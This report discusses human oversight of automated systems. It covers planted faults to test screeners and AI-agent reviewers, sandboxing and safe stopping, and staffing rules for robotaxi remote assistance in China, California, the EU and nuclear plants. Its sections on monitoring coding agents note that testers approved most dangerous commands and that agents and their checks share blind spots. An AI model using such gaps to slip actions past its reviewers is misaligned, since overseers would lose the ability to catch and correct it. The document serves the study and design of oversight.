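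In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who scored higher on these images were also more likely to stop testers who tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. The scores can therefore identify weaker screeners, but they overestimate how many real threats screeners catch, because some planted images look artificial or are too easy.

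A fair score also requires many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per person were enough for a first indication of a screener's performance, but at least 159 were needed for decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. As scores rose, they bunched together near the top, so even more images were needed. The bunching may have been partly because screeners had learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images.

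If someone reviews 200 AI agent actions a day, planting faults in 2% of them would give four tests a day, or 100 tests in 25 working days. That is practical for a permanent reviewer but too slow to detect that someone is tired on a particular afternoon. Pooling results across a team would give an earlier warning about the team as a whole.

Planted faults can also help people find real ones, because they make faults seem less rare. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T or O among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding 50 planted targets to 150 real searches raised the share of real targets they found from 68.7% to 74.4%, without more false alarms. For the letter planted most often, the share rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. In another experiment, planted targets did not help students find a letter that was never planted. An AI agent can fail in many ways, so a company would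 have to plant many kinds of fault and keep adding new ones.

The extra searches increased the work by a third and found about six more of every 100 real targets. Having a second person repeat a third of the searches in that time would find about seven more if the two people's misses were unrelated, but in practice two people often miss the same targets.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared these two uses of time in a simulation of breast screening. Either two people read every image, or one person did and used the time saved to read many additional images with planted tumours. Planting tumours led people to find more of the real ones but also to raise more false alarms, and Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that people got better at telling images with tumours from those without. The participants were not radiologists and the samples were small,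 but Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial.

A company may still want more suspicious reviewers if a missed fault is much worse than a false alarm. It is less clear that telling reviewers about their mistakes helps. *When experience does not promote expertise* tested security professionals on fake IDs and did not find that feedback reduced misses of rare fakes. In the letter experiments, planted targets helped even without feedback.

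*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes that companies using AI agents copy the airports' method. The planted action must never run, even if the reviewer approves it, as in Anthropic's tester study. Reviewers also need a way to report a suspicious action without assuming it is another test.

### Making it safe to stop

A company can also make it safer for a machine to wait for help. Interiano wrote that Aurora's trucks should stay safe even if no remote specialist answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. A staff shortage then causes a late delivery instead of a crash. But the truck needs somewhere safe to pull over, and during San Francisco's blackout, cars waited in the road instead.

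The equivalent for an AI agent is to work on a copy or in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes cannot affect anything important. The agent can stop there for hours without harming anyone. But Anthropic notes that users have to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and that giving the agent network access breaks the isolation. Some tasks, such as moving a live database, are also dangerous to leave half finished, so the agent needs a way to undo what it has started.

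Once machines can stop safely, a company can limit their activity to what its staff can handle, as Zoox's letter to Senator Markey describes. In the earlier example of a control centre with 20 agents, each car sent one request an hour, which took a minute to answer. If the company wants those agents busy no more than 70% of the time, they can support 840 cars. If roadworks double the requests, the limit falls to 420 cars.

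Such a limit reduces fare revenue, and it takes effect slowly because cars carrying passengers have to finish their trips. The company therefore has to act on forecasts of bad weather or large events as well as on current workload. Zoox has not published how often it withdraws cars or how well this works.

A similar limit would be easier to apply to coding agents, because finished code can wait for review. If three developers each review code for two hours a day, and each pull request takes 15 minutes, they can review 24 a day. The company could stop agents from starting new tasks whenever 24 pull requests are waiting. The agents would sometimes be idle, but approving unread code to keep them busy would defeat the purpose of review.

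### Lost skills, shared blind spots and higher quotas

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overseers can gradually lose the skills and knowledge they need to judge a system's output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. If everyone spent one day in ten on unassisted work, a company would need about 11% more staff, but it would also learn whether its people can still do the job when the software fails.

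Blind spots are harder to fix. In Anthropic's tester study, people were also more likely to miss the commands that the automated check missed, so adding a person provided less protection than the overall catch rates would suggest.

The agent and its check may share weaknesses too. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code used the same AI model for both. Using different models might help, but no model can reliably enforce a rule it hasn't been given. When a company plants faults to test its reviewers, it should therefore include some that its software has missed.

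A company can also use all the time that better design saves to raise the reviewer's quota. Suppose a reviewer handles 480 requests in an eight-hour day, or one a minute. If a filter settles 80% of them, the reviewer has 96 left and can spend five minutes on each. If the company then assigns the reviewer five times as many agents, the reviewer again has 480 requests and one minute for each, and these are all cases the filter could not settle. If the company only doubled the number of agents, it would get twice the output, and the reviewer would have two and a half minutes to think about each request, up from one before the filter.

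## Should the law fix a minimum staffing ratio?

A legal minimum can work if it counts people on duty, applies to one specific job, and lets a company use fewer people after proving in tests that the smaller team can cope. A single permanent number would go out of date as machines improve. Most existing rules regulate how fast people answer, how qualified they are, or what companies have to disclose, rather than setting a number.

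### China's one person per three robotaxis

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) set the best-known ratio for robotaxis, at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. A fully autonomous taxi may operate with a remote officer instead of one on board if the city government approves. Self-driving buses need an officer on board, and in principle trucks do too.

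Remote officers must be able to take control of a vehicle and handle emergencies. Their job is therefore closer to remote driving than to that of Waymo's agents, who respond to cars' requests for guidance. This makes the ratio less extreme than it looks next to Waymo's 43 vehicles per agent.

The ratio has little legal force because the guidelines are a trial version and contain no penalties of their own, but refer to existing safety laws. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, had found no final version when it published the English translation in October 2025. The guidelines allow local authorities to set stricter requirements and don't mention looser ones. Pony.ai was nevertheless aiming for one assistant per 30 vehicles.

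The guidelines' scope may explain this. They cover only vehicles with national product approval, while robotaxi companies have largely expanded under local trial permits. They also require a safety officer on board "highly" automated taxis. Engineers usually put today's robotaxis in that category because they can drive only in certain areas and conditions. Read literally, the guidelines would apply the remote ratio only to cars more capable than those now on the road.

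China suspended new robotaxi authorisations for several months after the Wuhan stoppage and had resumed them by late July 2026 (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026). In August, the government released a mandatory safety standard for automated driving that takes effect on 1 July 2027 (People's Daily, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). Manufacturers will have to ensure that their systems are as safe as human drivers (The Straits Times, *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). These measures concern permits and vehicles, which makes sense if the cars in Wuhan stopped because they lost their connection.

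### How NuScale got a different number

American nuclear regulation has a firmer minimum and a way to change it. Federal rules set the minimum crew according to how many reactors a site has and how many control rooms they share. A site with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift. The rules don't specify a crew for a control room that runs more than two reactors.

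NuScale, an American company, designed a plant in which one control room would run up to 12 small reactors. At four licensed operators per reactor, that would have taken 48 people per shift. NuScale instead tested crews on demanding events in a simulator, measuring their workload, situation awareness and task completion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted six licensed operators for 12 reactors and later approved a plan with three, or one for every four reactors.

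This was possible because the reactor can shut down and cool itself without an operator's help, which makes a slow response much less dangerous. The commission still set a minimum, but one that suited this design and was supported by evidence. However, simulator crews know they are being tested, and no NuScale plant has yet operated, so nobody knows how well three people would stay alert over years of quiet night shifts.

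### California's 30-second rule

California regulates how quickly driverless car companies respond to emergency officials. Since 1 July 2026, the companies have had to run a dedicated phone line for these officials and staff it so that a person answers within 30 seconds. Officials near a robotaxi must be able to reach someone just as quickly through a device in the car. The person who answers must know what the vehicle is doing and be able to immobilise it, let officials move it, or move it as they direct.

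The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could previously only suspend or revoke a company's permit. The regulations announced in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also let it limit a company's fleet size, operating area or speed. A regulator is more likely to use a penalty that doesn't shut down the whole service.

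The rule addresses a real failure. During the December 2025 blackout, one San Francisco dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo. But a company can meet the rule with very few people. The city's dispatchers called Waymo 31 times in about five hours. If each call had needed ten minutes and the calls had arrived at random, four people could have answered about 98% of them immediately. Other officials called too, so Waymo would have needed somewhat more staff, but still a small team.

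Those people would not have cleared the backlog of cars waiting for help. The 30-second limit applies to calls from officials, not to requests from vehicles, and answering the call satisfies it even if the road is still blocked.

### How California dropped its ratio

Earlier versions of state senator Dave Cortese's bill SB 1246 would have gone further. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026) describes the March version, which required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three robotaxis at all times. In May, senators loosened this to one for every five, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1246*. The Assembly then removed the ratio, and the governor signed the bill on 30 September.

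Applied to Waymo's fleet, which has about 70 agents on duty, the two ratios would have required:

| Ratio | People on duty for about 1,600 cars on the road | People on duty for all 3,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 533 | 1,000 |
| 1 to 5 | 320 | 600 |

The choice of which cars to count nearly doubles the requirement, so any law that sets a ratio has to specify which ones count. At $30 an hour, 320 people would cost about 40 cents a mile, compared with 9 cents for 70. That is still far below the $2 a mile for a person in the car, so even the stricter count would have left robotaxis with a cost advantage, though a noticeably smaller one.

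The bill's sponsor, the service workers' union SEIU, argued that the blackout had shown existing rules to be inadequate. The union also wanted the new remote jobs to be in the United States. The industry's association wanted the legislature to wait to see how the 30-second rule worked. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected that the ratio treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike and ignored how often cars request help. Both of its objections are sound. A remote driver can drive only one car at a time, so a ratio of one to three could be too lax for that job and too strict for someone who answers occasional questions.

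The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *SB 1246* (2026), which recommended removing the ratio, cites a study by Bogg and Birrell on how many automated vehicles one person can supervise. People did best with five and could temporarily cope with up to nine. With only three, they tended to mistake normal driving for a problem and intervene.

The committee concluded that research supported a ratio of one to five but that higher ratios were still safe. The study doesn't settle either point, because its participants watched vehicles continuously, which Waymo's agents don't do. It gives good reason to doubt that one to three would be best for continuous watching, but it is a poor basis for choosing a ratio for remote assistance.

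The committee's better argument was that cars will improve. Suppose a remote assistant with five cars is busy 40% of the time. If requests per car halve every year, the assistant will be busy 5% of the time after three years. A law fixing that ratio would still require the company to employ one assistant for every five cars, even though the assistants would have little to do. It would also give the company less reason to reduce requests, since doing so would no longer let it employ fewer assistants.

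### What the California law says instead

The enacted law (GovBuddy, *SB 1246*, 2026) takes effect on 1 July 2028. Companies must maintain staffing that lets remote workers "immediately respond to all calls or incidents for which their support is requested". They must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions they plan for. The staffing duty has an exception for wider telecommunications failures outside the company's direct control, but not for blackouts that leave the network working.

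Taken literally, this requirement is stricter than a one-to-five ratio. If every car requested help at once, a company would need one worker per car to respond to all of them immediately. The DMV or a court will presumably accept a short wait, but the law doesn't specify how short.

Its enforcement is also uneven. Cities can seek up to $5,000 when a company fails to send a technician to a stranded car immediately, and up to $10,000 per vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician. A shortage of remote assistants alone triggers neither penalty, so the state has to rely on its control over permits, which it cannot renew or expand unless the company certifies its compliance.

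The dropped ratio might not have been much easier to enforce. It carried a $5,000 penalty per violation. At one to five, Waymo's fleet would have needed 250 more people, who would have cost $60,000 per eight-hour shift at $30 an hour. If a court had counted each understaffed shift as one violation, paying the penalty would have been cheaper than hiring. A minimum ratio needs a penalty that grows with the number of missing people.

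### What the EU AI Act leaves unsaid

The EU's AI Act regulates the quality of oversight. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

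These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Neither article limits how many systems or decisions one person may oversee or sets a minimum time per decision or a minimum catch rate. A court could decide that someone handling 500 approvals an hour lacks the necessary support, or that such oversight isn't effective. But a company planning its staffing can't tell from the text whether 50 an hour would be acceptable.

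Article 14 sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. The rule doesn't limit how many matches one person may review. Two people who each glance at a match for a second would meet the two-person requirement, though arguably not the requirement for effective oversight.

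The duties would also cover few of the systems in the operating records above. The Act leaves most requirements for cars and civil drones to separate vehicle and aviation laws, and it excludes military systems. Its list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary content moderation or coding agents.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. The requirement gives false reassurance, which helps governments justify using flawed algorithms. It can also shift blame from the officials who chose the system to the worker who failed to correct it.

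Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could proceed.

His criticism applies to staffing ratios too. In Anthropic's test, each tester supervised only one coding agent and still approved 86% of the dangerous commands. A law is unlikely to require more supervisors per agent than that. A company could therefore meet a one-to-one minimum and advertise its human supervision while catching few dangerous actions.

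One reply is that people fail at some kinds of oversight and not others. Radiologists in a busy clinic still found 70% of cancers, and developers reject many of the plans that coding agents propose. A law can also require the conditions that make oversight effective, such as the time and power to intervene. Article 14 is meant to do this, although its reference to automation bias may not achieve much by itself, since Mackworth's observers did not detect more when he urged them to pay attention.

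Another reply, a political one, is that if lawmakers removed a weak oversight requirement, agencies might keep the algorithm without adopting Green's stricter review. A person who sometimes catches a mistake, or can at least hear a complaint, is better than nobody. This is a good reason to keep existing requirements until something better is in place, but regulators still need the evidence Green demands. Before accepting human supervision as a safeguard, they can test how often supervisors catch mistakes.

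### What disclosure rules would reveal

Disclosure rules let companies choose their own staffing but allow outsiders to judge the results. In January 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced the AV Safety Data Act, which would require federal regulators to collect data on miles driven, unplanned stops and injuries. In March, after every company had refused to disclose how often its remote staff step in, Markey's office said he was preparing a second bill. It would require "robust reporting" and set standards for connection delays and for remote staff's locations and qualifications. The announcement did not propose a minimum ratio. Neither proposal appears to have become law.

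Miles and stops would show whether cars are getting stuck less often, but judging whether anyone is overworked also requires the number of people on duty, the number of requests and the time taken to answer them.

California nearly collected some of this information. Earlier versions of SB 1246 would have made companies keep records of remote staffing and send monthly counts of interventions to the DMV and the state's utilities commission, which would have published them. The enacted version leaves out remote staffing and routine interventions. It requires quarterly records of technicians' response times, obstructions and emergencies, and the DMV will publish a summary for each company. California will therefore require companies to respond immediately to every request without routinely collecting the data needed to check whether they do.

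Definitions matter as much as the list of topics. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the DMV counts a car as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. Under this definition, only about 60 of the 1,593 long stops Waymo's cars made in the blackout area would count. The utilities commission counts stops of at least two minutes, which is a more useful measure of a staff shortage.

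Disclosure has limits even when the definitions are good. Disclosures under the EU's Digital Services Act have shown large cuts in moderation staff, but outsiders still can't tell how much harmful material moderators miss. A company can also publish its staffing levels without changing them.

### What nurse ratios achieved

Hospital nursing is the best-studied example of a legal minimum staffing ratio. California passed a law requiring minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in 1999, and the ratios took effect in 2004. They apply at all times, including during breaks, and vary with the type of ward. A nurse may have at most two patients in intensive care and, since 2005, at most five on a general medical or surgical ward. Hospitals have to add nurses when patients are sicker than usual.

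Staffing in California clearly rose, but the effect on patients is harder to establish. *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (Aiken et al., 2010) used hospital records and a 2006 survey of more than 22,000 nurses in California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. On medical and surgical wards, Californian nurses had about two fewer patients each than nurses in the other two states. It estimated that matching California's staffing would have reduced deaths among surgical patients by 14% in New Jersey and 11% in Pennsylvania.

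That study compared hospitals at one point in time, and the better-staffed ones may also have had better equipment or management. *The Effect of a Hospital Nurse Staffing Mandate on Patient Health Outcomes* (Andrew Cook and colleagues, 2012) instead compared changes over time in Californian hospitals that had to hire nurses with changes in those that already had enough. The first group hired more nurses, but its patients did not do measurably better on the two outcomes examined, bedsores and deaths after treatable complications.

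*California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation* (Barbara Mark and colleagues, 2013) compared California with other states before and after the law. Deaths after complications fell more in some groups of Californian hospitals than in other states, but infections caused by medical care rose more in some groups. This may be because additional nurses noticed and recorded more infections, a problem for any measure that depends on staff reporting what they see.

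The strongest evidence for ratios comes from Queensland, Australia, which introduced them in 27 public hospitals in 2016. *Effects of Nurse-to-Patient Ratio Legislation* (McHugh et al., 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others. The odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with ratios and did not fall significantly in the others. Shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about twice what the extra nurses cost. The government chose which hospitals would have ratios, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result, but the study is more convincing than Aiken's because it compares changes in both groups.

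The cost of a minimum ratio depends on whether enough workers are available. After California's law, nurses' wages in the state's cities grew by up to 12 percentage points more than in cities elsewhere, according to an earlier study by Mark and colleagues. A sudden minimum for remote assistants could also push up wages, especially since some new assistants take months to train.

Several features of the nurse law would suit machine supervision. It counts people on duty, applies during breaks, sets different numbers for different jobs and treats each number as a minimum. But a supervisor with fewer machines may have nothing useful to do, whereas a nurse with fewer patients can give each one more care. Unlike patients' needs, machines' need for help can also halve after a software update, and a software fault can make thousands of them need help at once.

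Hospital deaths are common enough for researchers to measure how staffing affects them. Serious robotaxi crashes are much rarer, so a government that set a ratio for robotaxis might wait years to learn whether the ratio had helped.

### A minimum that companies can test their way out of

Critics of a fixed ratio underrate how easy it is to check. An inspector can count people and machines without trusting the company's data or predicting how many machines will fail together. Suppose a blackout makes every car request one minute of help at once. Remote staff could clear the queue in five minutes with one agent per five cars, but would need 23 minutes at Waymo's estimated 23 cars on the road per agent, even if nothing else went wrong.

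A performance standard adapts better than a fixed ratio. If the law requires companies to answer 99% of requests within 30 seconds, a company with worse cars must employ more people than one with better cars. But fast answers can be wrong. The agent in the Austin school bus case could have answered "No" quickly enough to meet any response-time target and still been wrong. The standard therefore has to cover accuracy as well as speed, and because the company holds the data, someone independent has to check both.

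Lawmakers could set a default ratio and allow exceptions for companies that can justify them, as nuclear regulation does. If the default were one remote assistant for every ten cars on the road, a company that wanted one for every 40 would have to show that its assistants could answer realistic requests correctly during an ordinary shift, near the end of a long one and during a simulated blackout. The permission would lapse if requests per mile rose or if the company gave assistants another job. A company that refused to share its data could keep operating at the default.

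That last condition would weaken a company's incentive to withhold data. At present, a company loses little by keeping its data secret. Under this rule, it would have to share the figures with the regulator, though not with its competitors, to qualify for the cheaper staffing ratio.

In California, staffing tests could become part of the safety case, the document companies must already submit with a permit application to show evidence that their vehicles are safe. The DMV can bring in outside experts to assess the safety case, according to the law firm Covington.

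Testing would still leave difficulties. Companies would train staff for the test, regulators would need expertise they may not have, and any default ratio would be somewhat arbitrary at first. A strict default could also favour large companies that can afford the tests. Testing suits remote assistance much better than coding agents, because a coding agent's supervisor is often the customer and no inspector can count who is on duty. For coding agents, a regulator could instead test how many dangerous actions get past both the person and the automated check.
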